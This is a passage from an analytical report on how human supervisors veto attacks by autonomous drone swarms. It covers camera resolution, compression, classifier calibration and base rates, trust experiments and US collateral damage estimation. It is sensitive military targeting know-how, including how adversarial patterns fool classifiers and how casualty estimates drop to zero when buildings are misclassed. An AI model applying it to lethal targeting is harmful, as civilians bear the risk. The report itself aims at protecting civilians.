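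The viewing angle also affects accuracy. Leachtenauer found that, in the visible-light images, observers were wrong in 15 per cent of side views, 23 per cent of oblique views and 42 per cent of front or rear views, with 432 answers for each viewpoint. Part of the reason is that a vehicle looks smaller from the end. A view from directly above is also harder, because the outline is less informative and observers have to rely more on fine detail. In one study that Leachtenauer reviews, observers needed about 30 scan lines across a tank seen from above, and at least 45 across trucks and engineering vehicles, to be correct more than 90 per cent of the time. If the attacking drone is approaching the truck from behind, a swarm, unlike a single drone, can add a side view from a neighbouring drone to the alert.

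### Still or short clip, and how old

Movement makes small objects easier to see. Sjaardema and colleagues report that modellers usually set the threshold for a moving target at two thirds of the value for a stationary one. If that holds for Johnson's soldier, walking lowers the detection threshold from 1.5 cycles to 1 and raises the chance of noticing a person at 400 m from 50 to about 82 per cent. A clip can also show details that a still cannot, such as whether someone is loading the truck or climbing out of it. *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects* (Young, Bakir and colleagues, 2010) used a rating scale for video in which every task includes something that an observer can judge only from movement.

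But watching a two-second clip takes more than a quarter of the supervisor's time, and the drone's motion shifts the whole picture unless software steadies it. A sensible alert would show a sharp still of the truck next to a short repeating clip of the wider scene, so the supervisor can study the still and notice movement in the clip.

Either picture needs its age in seconds printed on it. At 50 km/h, the truck would travel about 140 m in ten seconds. Someone walking from the farm building would reach the parked truck in about 21 seconds, so if the picture is 25 seconds old, a resident could now be standing next to it. The software may also have labelled the truck from an earlier frame in which it stood side-on, or the display may show the sharpest frame when the supervisor needs the latest one. If the frame used for the label isn't the latest, the alert should show both and mark which one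 led to the label.

### Visible light or thermal

A thermal camera records heat, so it works in darkness, and a warm person can stand out against a cold wall. It is less useful for telling vehicles apart. Leachtenauer reports that observers needed 7.5 cycles to identify 12 vehicles in visible light and 11.5 to identify the same vehicles in infrared. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that thermal images are very difficult for an untrained person to interpret.

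Thermal images also change with conditions in ways a supervisor might not expect. A vehicle that has just been driven has hot wheels and a hot engine, but once it cools it can almost disappear into the background. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two scenes with the same hot vehicle in the same place, which is obvious in the first but hard to find in the second, where the objects around it have warmed up. A painted red cross may hardly show in a thermal image because it has nearly the same temperature as the panel it is painted on. By day, the visible image is therefore better for checking the label and looking for emblems, with the thermal image alongside it to help find people. At night the supervisor may have only the thermal image, and will need more pixels on the truck to reach the same certainty.

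### The box and the label

Detection software normally draws a box around an object and prints a label beside it. If a wide view shows three vehicles, the supervisor needs a mark to see quickly which one the drone is about to attack. But a mark also draws attention away from the rest of the scene. Donohue reports Herschel Self's 1969 finding that people looking for targets search the likely areas repeatedly and completely avoid areas they have dismissed. They could take minutes to find a target in an unlikely place, even when it was large and clear enough to recognise at once. A supervisor whose eyes go straight to the boxed truck could easily miss a person in the farmhouse doorway. If the software has detected that person, it should draw a box around them too, in a different colour.

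The box can also hide evidence. At 400 m, a line one pixel thick covers a strip 17 cm wide, and a tight box runs along the truck's edges, which show much of its shape. Four corner marks just outside the truck would point to it equally well.

A label such as "truck" could raise the supervisor's confidence without improving the check. In tests like those of Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, the organisers deliberately remove every clue except the image, so the thresholds apply to people who haven't been told what they are looking at. A supervisor who reads "truck" before looking at 14 pixels has the easier task of judging whether this could be a truck, and will often say yes to a van or a tractor.

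There is some evidence that people can work well with a machine's suggestion. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reviews a 2014 study by Helldin in which people classified targets with no automated help, with the machine's proposed answer, or with that answer and the reasons for it. People performed better when they were shown more, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose. The third group also had far more information on the screen, and participants thought that more training would have made them faster and better. The study supports giving people the machine's answer when they have time to question it, but a ten-second window removes much of that time. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a box from that of a label. To find out what a label does in a veto system, a force could show supervisors the same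 images with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, and count how many bad attacks they stop in each case.

### What a weak radio link removes

An uncompressed colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 22 million bits. Over a radio link that carries one million bits a second (1 Mbit/s), it would take 22 seconds to arrive, more than twice the veto window. Uncompressed live video at 30 frames a second would need about 660 times the link's capacity. Jamming, distance and hills weaken links further, and drones that announce attacks at the same time may have to share one.

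Video compression makes up the difference by discarding information. Typical methods divide the picture into small blocks, describe each block approximately, and send mainly what has changed since the previous frame. *The effects of Compression on Video Imagery*, an explanatory page from the supplier Metromatics, shows an example in which small connectors became grey blobs and a line of text became a grey bar. The company says viewers hardly notice such losses while a clip is playing.

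Camera motion and heavy compression together make faint detail hard to see. *Visual Acuity and Contrast Sensitivity with compressed motion video* reports an experiment from the Dutch research organisation TNO in which people judged which way small triangles pointed. The video came from a camera that stood still or turned at one or two degrees a second, and it was either uncompressed or sent at 4, 2 or 1 Mbit/s. Motion and compression hardly changed the size of the smallest triangle people could make out, but their ability to see low-contrast triangles fell dramatically when the camera moved and the compression was heavy. An attacking drone on a weak link has both a moving camera and heavily compressed video. Its picture might still look sharp and show the hard edge of the truck's roof, but lose a person in a brown coat against a brown wall.

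Counting pixels or cycles can miss this loss, because Johnson's criteria depend only on the finest pattern that an observer can resolve. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's proposed replacement also counts how clearly coarser detail shows. At each level of detail, it divides the target's contrast by the smallest contrast that an observer could see through the system, takes the square root, and adds up the results. Washed-out video gets a lower score even if the number of pixels stays the same.

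Compressing video impairs recognition (telling what an object is) before detection (seeing that it is there). *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance* reports an early study for an American army drone, in which operators looked for vehicles in video of 256 by 262 pixels. Recognition suffered once the video was compressed by a factor of 7.5, and detection at a factor of 15. Modern methods preserve much more at a given data rate, so these ratios are out of date. But the order implies that a supervisor on a weakening link would still see an object on the road after losing the ability to tell what it is.

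A designer could have the drone send a small square of the image uncompressed and compress the wide view heavily. A square of 100 by 100 pixels, which covers about 17 m at the truck's distance, takes only a quarter of a second to send at 1 Mbit/s, but nearly five seconds if twenty drones share the link and all announce attacks at once. Heavy compression would also remove faint detail from the wide view, perhaps including the person by the wall, so the display should warn the supervisor when the view is too compressed to rule out people.

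### Waiting for a sharper picture

Flying closer gives the drone a better picture but uses up the veto window. The figures below apply Johnson's thresholds and the probability formula to the wide 30-degree camera, assuming good contrast and unlimited viewing time.

| Distance | Time left to veto | Pixels across truck | Chance of identifying truck | Pixels across person | Chance of detecting person | Chance of recognising person |
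|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 10 s | 14 | 38% | 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 300 m | 5 s | 18 | 62% | 4 | 74% | 12% |
| 200 m | 0 s | 27 | 89% | 6 | 94% | 31% |

The chance of identifying the truck reaches 90 per cent at about 196 m, just after the last moment for a veto, and the chance of recognising the person reaches 50 per cent only at about 157 m. Delaying the alert until 300 m would improve the first picture, but the same transmission and reaction delays would leave the supervisor only two and a half seconds to decide. An alert at 400 m with a picture that keeps updating is better, provided the supervisor knows the early version is too coarse to judge much from.

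A civilian simulator already has a display of this kind. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a search-and-rescue task in which, by default, five drones investigate 12 possible casualty locations. As a drone approaches a location, a window opens with a simulated camera image that starts out coarse and sharpens step by step. The user can press "Casualty" or "No Casualty" as soon as the picture is clear enough, so the drone doesn't have to complete its approach. The demonstration measures performance as classifications per minute multiplied by accuracy. Hunt and colleagues ran the swarm without human help as a benchmark and expected people to beat it, but they report no results from users.

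With this score, such a display could easily reward haste. A user who makes six classifications a minute and gets 80 per cent right scores 4.8, while one who makes four and gets them all right scores 4. That may be acceptable for a rescue team with many places to search. Waiting is also harmless in the rescue task, because the drone flies on and finds out whether there is a casualty. A veto system would need a score that counts missed vetoes more heavily than needless ones.

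The designer can ease the conflict with the longer lens, which gives the truck 42 pixels at 400 m, or with a drone that circles until its picture is good enough. The designer can also set a minimum number of pixels for each judgment. For example, a person anywhere in the weapon's danger area should appear at least eight pixels across, roughly Johnson's recognition threshold, while there is still time to veto. If the swarm cannot provide that, it should attack only if the supervisor approves, instead of treating silence as permission. Eight pixels give only about an even chance of recognising someone, so a cautious commander would set the minimum higher.

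### What no picture settles

Even with better cameras, the supervisor can't answer some of the questions that matter most. The truck could carry soldiers, prisoners or a farmer's children, and at 400 m its windscreen is only a few pixels high. Getting closer may not help, because glass reflects the sky in visible light and blocks most of the heat that a thermal camera detects. If the cargo is under canvas, the supervisor can't tell whether it is shells or animal feed. A picture of the farm building can't show whether anyone is inside.

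People in the open can be hard to judge too. *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012) treats a carried weapon as a clue because, in conflicts against irregular fighters, there is no direct way to tell friend from foe in an image. The researchers recorded a person holding 13 objects in turn at four distances. They divided the observer's task into three steps: seeing that a person is carrying something, telling whether it is a weapon or a civilian tool, and naming it. At 400 m, a rifle 5 cm across its narrow side would cover about a third of a pixel in the drone's wide image, so the supervisor couldn't see that the person was carrying anything. Even a supervisor who could see the rifle clearly wouldn't know whether its owner was an enemy fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding livestock.

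Information on these points has to come from other sources, such as earlier surveillance of the truck, reports from troops nearby or the known positions of friendly forces. If the swarm has none, the alert should say "occupants and cargo: unknown" beside the picture. Otherwise the supervisor could easily assume from a sharp image of the truck's exterior that somebody has checked the inside.

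## The classifier's confidence

An alert will usually show, beside the picture, the recognition program's score for its label, such as the 89 per cent in Scaleout's demonstration. A supervisor can compare this score with the 5 per cent veto threshold only if labels with that score are right 89 times in 100. Many classifiers' scores don't match their accuracy even on images like those they were trained on, and a match found on the test range may not hold on the farm road.

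### Where the score comes from

A neural network that classifies images finally computes a raw number for each class it has learned. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total of the results. Suppose the drone's network has three classes, and for the object on the farm road it computes 5.0 for "military truck", 1.7 for "ambulance" and 1.0 for "tractor". The shares are 95, 3 and 2 per cent, so the alert reads "military truck, 95%".

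This calculation does not take into account how often the network has been right. If every raw number were doubled, the network would choose the same labels and make the same mistakes, but the truck's score would rise to 99.8 per cent. Training can easily inflate the raw numbers, because the usual method keeps raising the correct label's score even on images that the network already labels correctly. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who rely on the highest softmax scores can make worse decisions for this reason.

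The network also has to divide 100 per cent among the classes it knows. It will classify a horsebox on the farm road as a military truck, an ambulance or a tractor, possibly with a high score, because it has no other classes. Some detection programs score each class separately, so all the scores can be low, but those scores still depend on training and need the same checks.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the labels it scores at 95 per cent are correct, about 70 per cent of those it scores at 70 per cent are correct, and so on. To test this, a force can run the classifier on images whose contents it already knows, sort the labels into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

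ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *n* is the total number of labels, *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*, *a*ₘ the share of those that are correct, and *c*ₘ their average score. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images. One bin holds 600 labels with an average score of 95 per cent, but only 80 per cent of them are correct, so a score of 95 per cent from this classifier means about an 80 per cent chance that the label is correct. The other bin holds 400 labels with an average score of 70 per cent, of which 65 per cent are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

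A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If one truck in ten is military, a program that labels every truck "civilian, 90%" has an ECE of zero and never finds a military truck. Because the ECE is an average, it can also hide dangerous overconfidence on a small group of images. If 20 of the 1,000 images show trucks in snow, and the classifier scores them all at 95 per cent but gets only nine right, they add at most one percentage point to the ECE. A force should therefore measure calibration separately for each season, sensor and distance, and for each kind of civilian vehicle it expects to meet.

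If the scores are consistently too high, the software can divide all the raw numbers by a constant chosen to fit the test images. This would bring the inflated 99.8 per cent back to 95 without changing any label, but how well the correction works depends on the images used to choose the constant.

Supervisors probably won't notice poor calibration. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which only 26 per cent of the participants working with an overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high. The group as a whole misused the AI's advice (in this field, misuse normally means accepting wrong advice) 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people with a well-calibrated AI. A supervisor in a war would have even less chance of noticing, because they may never learn what the targets were.

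### Unfamiliar scenes and altered objects

Zhang and colleagues used a network that was well calibrated on ordinary photographs and labelled 82.5 per cent of them correctly, choosing from 1,000 labels. They then tried 15 kinds of artificial damage to the images and kept the five that reduced its accuracy most, which were snow, frost and three kinds of blur. A fast drone in a northern winter could meet several of these at once. Their experiment included 20 damaged images that they classed as hard because the network gave the true label little probability. Its top label was right for only one of them, partly because the images were selected this way. Still, a force that tested this network only in good weather would learn little about its accuracy in snow.

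Because of how it learns, the network can still give high scores when it fails in these ways. During training, it finds boundaries that separate the classes in its training images. A new image can be unlike all of those images and still lie far on the "military truck" side of a boundary, which gives it a high raw score. This may be why drones in the Swarm Forge test proposed attacking white pickups.

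Objects can change too. A farmer who welds a frame to a truck and covers it with green canvas may accidentally give it a military outline. An enemy can change an object's appearance on purpose, and someone with a copy of the network can calculate which painted pattern would most increase the raw number for a wrong class. The software computes the score from that number, so the wrong label may come with a very high score. A supervisor should not take a score of 99 per cent as evidence that nobody has tampered with the object.

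Repeated classifications don't necessarily make a label more reliable. If three classifiers were each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. But three drones running the same software and looking at the same truck through the same snow will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that all three are wrong could remain close to 5 per cent. Errors also tend to repeat across the 300 frames that one camera delivers in ten seconds. An alert should say "Confirmed by three drones" only if the drones have different sensors or clearly different views, and it should show the supervisor which of these applies.

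### Why the share of military trucks matters

Even a classifier that works as it did in testing can be wrong about most of the trucks it flags as military. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of military trucks and 5 per cent of civilian ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 passing trucks.

| | One truck in ten is military | One truck in fifty is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 100 | 20 |
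| Military trucks flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Civilian trucks flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flagged trucks that are military | 95 of 140 (68%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |

Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of military trucks and 5 per cent of civilian ones. If *b* is the share of trucks that are military (the base rate), the chance that a flagged truck is military is 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)). On a test range where half the trucks are military, the chance is 95 per cent. A force could calibrate its classifier there, confirm that a score of "95%" is accurate, and then send it to a road where fewer trucks are military. A truck with the same score would then have a 68 per cent chance of being military if one truck in ten on the road is, and a 28 per cent chance if one in fifty is.

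The correction is simple to calculate with odds. On the range, where half the trucks were military, a score of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1 that a truck is military. On a road with one military truck for every nine civilian ones, the software divides those odds by nine and gets 19 to 9, which is 68 per cent. To meet the supervisor's limit of a 5 per cent chance that the truck is civilian, the original score would have to be about 99.4 per cent on this road and 99.9 per cent where one truck in fifty is military. Few test sets contain enough images to show that scores so close to 100 per cent are accurate.

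Knowing the base rate is the hard part. In the earlier example, the commander assumed that the army had closed the farm road to civilian traffic. If the closure meant that nine trucks in ten were military, a score of 95 per cent would become odds of 171 to 1 that the truck was military, and the chance of hitting a civilian truck would be about 0.6 per cent. But the alert also showed that two cars had used the road since noon. If the closure has failed and only one truck in ten is military, the chance of hitting a civilian truck rises to 32 per cent, although the picture and the classifier's output are the same. An alert that shows "95%" in one corner and "road closed: contradicted" in another leaves the supervisor to work out that risk in a few seconds.

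The swarm's attacks also change the base rate. If it destroys 80 of the 100 military trucks and none of the 900 civilian ones, only 20 of the remaining 920 trucks are military, and about 30 per cent of its flags are correct. A supervisor may be most inclined to trust the swarm at this point, having just watched a run of correct flags.

Software could recalculate the chance that a target is military as the base rate changes, using the commander's staff's estimate of that rate. Their estimate may be poor, so a range, such as "military: 28–68%", would be more honest than a single figure. When even the upper end is far below 95 per cent, the supervisor can see without an exact figure that the classifier's label alone can't justify the attack.

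### A number, a word, a list or a warning

A percentage is the only one of these formats that a supervisor can compare directly with a veto threshold. It can also strongly sway people's judgement of what they see for themselves. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. The students then read a detection aid's advice, with its confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent shown as a number and a coloured bar, and said whether there was an enemy target. When the images were clear, they reported targets in 26, 40 and 63 per cent of the empty ones at the three confidence levels, against 36 per cent without the aid. When the images were poor, the figures were 41, 58 and 81 per cent, against 57 per cent without the aid.

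The scores in this experiment were accurate. Targets were present in 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the images with those scores, so the students had good reason to report more targets when the score was higher. Yet with poor images and a score of 75 per cent, they reported a target in four out of five images that had none. In a veto system, most of these errors would be missed vetoes. Spain and Bliss also gave half the students an aid with an impressive name and description, and the other half an aid described as obsolete. With poor images and 50 per cent confidence, the first group reported false targets 68 per cent of the time and the second 58 per cent. A sales pitch or an enthusiastic briefing could therefore affect how supervisors respond to a score, even if the score is accurate.

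Words such as "highly confident" are quicker to read than numbers, but the supervisor must know what they mean. If "highly confident" means 90 per cent, as it did in one of the experiments below, the chance of error is twice the 5 per cent limit, yet the phrase would encourage the supervisor to let the attack through.

The supervisor needs to know about doubt that affects the attack, but both formats describe doubt about the label. Suppose one alert scores an object at 60 per cent for "military truck" and 39 per cent for "armoured carrier". The label is uncertain, but the chance that the vehicle is military is 99 per cent. Another alert gives 90 per cent for "military truck" and 10 per cent for "ambulance", which is far more worrying despite the higher top score. The software should add up the scores for all the classes that would make the attack wrong, after correcting for calibration and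 the base rate, and show the total.

With a ranked list of possible classes, the supervisor knows what to look for. If "ambulance" is second, the supervisor has a reason to check the truck's side for a red cross, which a confidence score of 95% alone would not provide. But a military tanker may rank second and the ambulance third, so the alert should show the most likely civilian or protected class wherever it ranks.

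The list can also vary in length. To make a conformal prediction set, the software adds up the shares from the top label downwards and stops when the total reaches a threshold. The designers use images with known labels to choose a threshold at which the set contains the right label at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. That rate is an average over all images like the ones they used, so it could be lower for ambulances, and the guarantee no longer holds when the scene changes.

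Zhang and colleagues tested these formats on 600 people, who each labelled 16 images, 12 of them damaged. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the others saw the network's top label with its score, its ten best labels with their scores, or a prediction set. On ordinary images, participants who saw the sets were no more accurate than those who saw the other two displays, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on damaged images, especially when they were small. For the 20 hard, damaged images, the sets included the right label 18 times and the ten best labels included it eight times. However, the sets averaged 30 labels for half of these images and 91 for the other half. Participants took about 75 seconds per image, ten times as long as the supervisor has.

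In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people were more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of fixed length in all three tasks, though not always faster than people without help. A drone classifier with a dozen classes would also produce much shorter sets than a network with 1,000. The main risk would then be that the supervisor treats every label in the set as equally likely, a response modelled in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). A supervisor who read "truck, ambulance" as an even chance would veto many sound attacks, so the list needs a percentage beside each label.

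None of these formats covers an object or scene that the classifier doesn't know. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, treats the possibility that a target is none of the known types as a separate problem from imprecise or conflicting evidence. The software could measure how far the current image lies from the classifier's training images and warn "scene unlike training data". The display should probably then remove the confidence score, because it has little meaning for such a scene and a supervisor who sees "95%" beside the warning may well trust the score over the warning.

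A second program could instead learn in which situations the first one makes mistakes. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, plan to test an aid of this kind. So far they have published only the baseline, in which 35 people without the aid sorted ships into friendly, uncertain and suspect with about 81 per cent accuracy. When wrong, these participants tended to choose the less threatening class. With either kind of warning, a designer would have to decide what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. If every truck in winter sets off the warning and the attacks go ahead anyway, supervisors will soon learn to ignore it. A rule that the swarm must wait for approval whenever the warning appears would at least give every warning an effect.

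### What the experiments found

Showing confidence case by case helped pilots in an experiment reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. This last benefit wouldn't carry over to a veto, because a supervisor can't reverse an attack after the truck explodes.

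Soldiers' identification aids raise a related problem. A device on a rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary for Canada's defence research agency, describes simulator experiments on such aids. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability but relied on it appropriately once they were told the true figure. The researchers judged this by calculating how ready to fire a person should be, given the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome, and comparing that with what participants did.

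Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability, apparently in the work they published in full in 2011. Participants were better at telling friend from enemy when the symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with identity than when it showed the two separately. For a drone alert, this is a reason to put the doubt on the target's box or label instead of in a corner of the screen. But fading could be a poor choice under management by exception, since the alerts that most need attention would be the faintest. A mark that becomes bolder as doubt grows would be safer, though nobody seems to have tested it against a fading one.

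The least encouraging result is in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, it also displayed a rating of "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. These students used the ratings. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Overall, they did no better than the 64 students who saw no confidence information.

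The difference from the pilots is partly due to arithmetic. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that McGuirl and Sarter's system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent of the time when it was low. For simplicity, the table assumes that high and low confidence are equally common and that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| | Pilots' icing system | Students' vehicle program |
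|---|---|---|
| Right when confidence is high | 89% | 90% |
| Right when confidence is low | 25% | 60% |
| Accuracy of someone who always follows it | 57% | 75% |
| Accuracy of someone who follows it only when confidence is high | 82% | 65% |

Pilots could do much better just by rejecting low-confidence advice, and some did. Students who tried this would do worse than those who ignored the confidence information. They could benefit from a "somewhat confident" rating only by checking the advice more closely and finding the errors, and apparently they didn't.

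A confidence display helps directly when its levels fall on either side of the point where the best decision changes. Under the supervisor's 5 per cent limit on doubt, confidence levels of 90 and 60 per cent both call for a veto unless the picture or other evidence reduces the doubt, so distinguishing between them wouldn't help the supervisor decide. Distinguishing between 99 and 80 per cent would help, if those levels were accurate.

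The students' results also look less discouraging if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a supervisor stops 60 of every 100 bad attacks and 20 of every 100 sound ones, and a change in the display raises these figures to 80 and 40. By the standard measure of discrimination, the supervisor is no better at telling the attacks apart, only more willing to veto. But if ten attacks in 100 are bad, the change prevents two more of them and adds 18 needless vetoes, which is worthwhile if a missed veto is nineteen times as bad as a needless one. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, saw a similar shift when they made the features of simulated friends and enemies less certain. Participants' readiness to shoot changed, but they remained equally good at distinguishing friends from enemies.

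Tatasciore and colleagues also varied the program's transparency (how much it showed of its reasons and expected results). In the high-transparency half of the missions, the students saw which vehicle the program rated better on each measure, which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, and how these changed the scores. If it had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol. High transparency improved discrimination, sped up correct decisions, and reduced workload. Discrimination improved because the students accepted more of the correct advice, but they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though they could have found the errors on the screen. In a veto system, this would mean fewer needless vetoes but no increase in correct ones. High transparency also did not make the confidence information more useful.

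Recent studies disagree on whether showing an AI's confidence helps people judge when to follow its advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that it led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their performance did not directly improve. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier work, including one study that found no evidence of better accuracy and another in which the effect of confidence depended on how accurate people believed the AI to be.

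A supervisor who feels sure about the truck may feel that way partly because of the "95%" beside it, so the supervisor's certainty is not an independent check on the score. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People were also almost as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice.

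The participants in these experiments had to make an active choice, and running out of time did not set off an attack. Low confidence slows people down, as it did for Tatasciore's students and for the users of a breast-cancer aid in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). The extra time is probably well spent in a clinic, but in a veto system the drone attacks if the supervisor is still studying a truck when the window closes, and this is most likely when the classifier is unsure. A low score should therefore give the supervisor more time, for example by making the drone circle, or require approval before the drone goes any closer.

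## The estimate of harm to civilians

Even if the truck is military, the attack could harm people in the farm building 30 m away. The swarm therefore needs a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon would do to civilians and civilian objects at a given place and time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how American analysts make one. A 2024 edition replaced it, but the official course still teaches the same five levels of analysis, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026).

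### The five levels

At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a circle around the target and looks for civilian or protected objects inside it. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely errors in aim and target position. If the circle is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. Otherwise the analyst goes on to the next level, where the circle is usually smaller but the commander has less choice of weapon and fuze. The radii below are examples from teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2017).

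| Level | What sets the radius | Example radius | Farm building 30 m from the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The furthest-reaching conventional weapon in the arsenal | 500 m | Inside, so continue |
| 2 | The furthest-reaching precision-guided weapon | 200 m | Inside, so continue |
| 3 | The chosen warhead and fuze: beyond the circle, a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound | 100 m | Inside, so continue |
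| 4 | Blast damage to buildings from a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | 20 m | Outside, so "4 Low" |
| 5 | No new radius: the analyst estimates casualties | – | Not reached |

With these radii, the analyst would never estimate casualties at the farm. But level 4 relies on earth or walls to absorb the warhead's fragments, and a small drone that explodes against a truck can't meet that condition. Unless its warhead has an exemption, the analyst would go straight from level 3 to level 5 and calculate:

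casualties = (affected floor area / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 if the building lies only partly or wholly in the outer half. The number of people comes from a table of building types, with separate figures for day, night and special events.

Suppose the warhead's 40 m radius covers half of a two-storey farmhouse with 2,000 square feet of floor. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 1 × 4 × 0.25, or one casualty. If it gives two by day, the estimate is 0.5. If the building is a barn and the analyst classes it as a warehouse, with 0.4 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 0.1. The analyst rounds up to a whole number, so the result is 1 in all three cases. The rules also let analysts disregard clearly uninhabitable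 structures, such as animal pens and roofless buildings. If an analyst wrongly puts the farm building in that group, the estimate falls to zero even if a family is sheltering there.

### Who may approve the attack

Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compares the casualty estimate with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the estimate for some time of day is at or below the cut-off, the result is "5 Low" and the attack may go ahead only at that time. One of Van Hoofstat's training examples is a headquarters with an estimate of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the instruction is to attack only at night. Under the American rules, 12 expected casualties would therefore count as low.

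If every estimate exceeds the cut-off, the result is "5 High", and the attack needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated that authority. Ten seconds of silence from a supervisor can't replace that approval, so the lack of a veto should count as permission only for attacks with a low estimate.

The trade newspaper Defense Daily reports that American doctrine dropped the cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the paper that a cut-off, or something like it, forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm they would accept. A fixed figure can also block an attack that a commander thinks is justified. The paper says Lloyd Austin, the general who later became defence secretary, gave commanders some flexibility in such cases.

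### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts don't count people whose presence they can't predict, such as pedestrians and the occupants of passing cars. The estimate therefore excludes someone walking from the farmhouse to the road, who may be in more danger than anyone indoors. Analysts also assume that the weapon works as designed, and they leave out secondary explosions, which could reach far beyond 40 m if the truck is full of shells.

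The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2015 that nobody had characterised the debris that explosions throw out of buildings, although troops had seen it cause serious harm. Ten years later, *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes tests still under way to measure how this debris affects people and nearby structures.

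The largest omission from the estimate may be the risk that the people in the truck are civilians. The estimate covers only bystanders, on the assumption that the target is military, but according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the attack would harm three people in the truck and there is a 5 per cent chance that they are civilians, the expected civilian harm is 0.15 people. At 32 per cent, the figure worked out earlier for a road where one truck in ten is military, it is almost one person. The software should therefore add this risk to the risk to bystanders or show the two side by side.

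A small attack drone may not need an estimate at all. The instruction exempts direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and most aircraft guns, because the danger from them depends mainly on where the rounds land. In a letter attached to Manes (2010), a declaration in a lawsuit over drone strikes, the Defense Department explains that weapons fired by drones generally get the same treatment as those fired by other aircraft. The letter doesn't settle how to treat a drone that is itself the warhead.

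### How long it takes and what software can prepare

The Joint Targeting School allows 11.5 hours for 28 practice estimates, or about 25 minutes each. These are classroom times for beginners. An experienced analyst with good software would be faster, but the students probably don't have to gather the intelligence themselves. A supervisor with seven and a half seconds can only check the finished estimate.

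When time is short, American forces use a "field" estimate, typically a spoken judgment by aircrew, a forward observer or a controller who directs air strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and they usually don't authorise level 4 analysis for it.

Staff can prepare much of the full estimate before the swarm takes off. They can load the warhead's radius, the outlines and types of buildings, and the usual number of occupants at each hour. For moving targets, the instruction lets analysts draw the radius around buildings along the expected route instead of around the target. Software could prepare a 40 m zone around every building on the farm road, then only check during the mission whether the truck was inside one.

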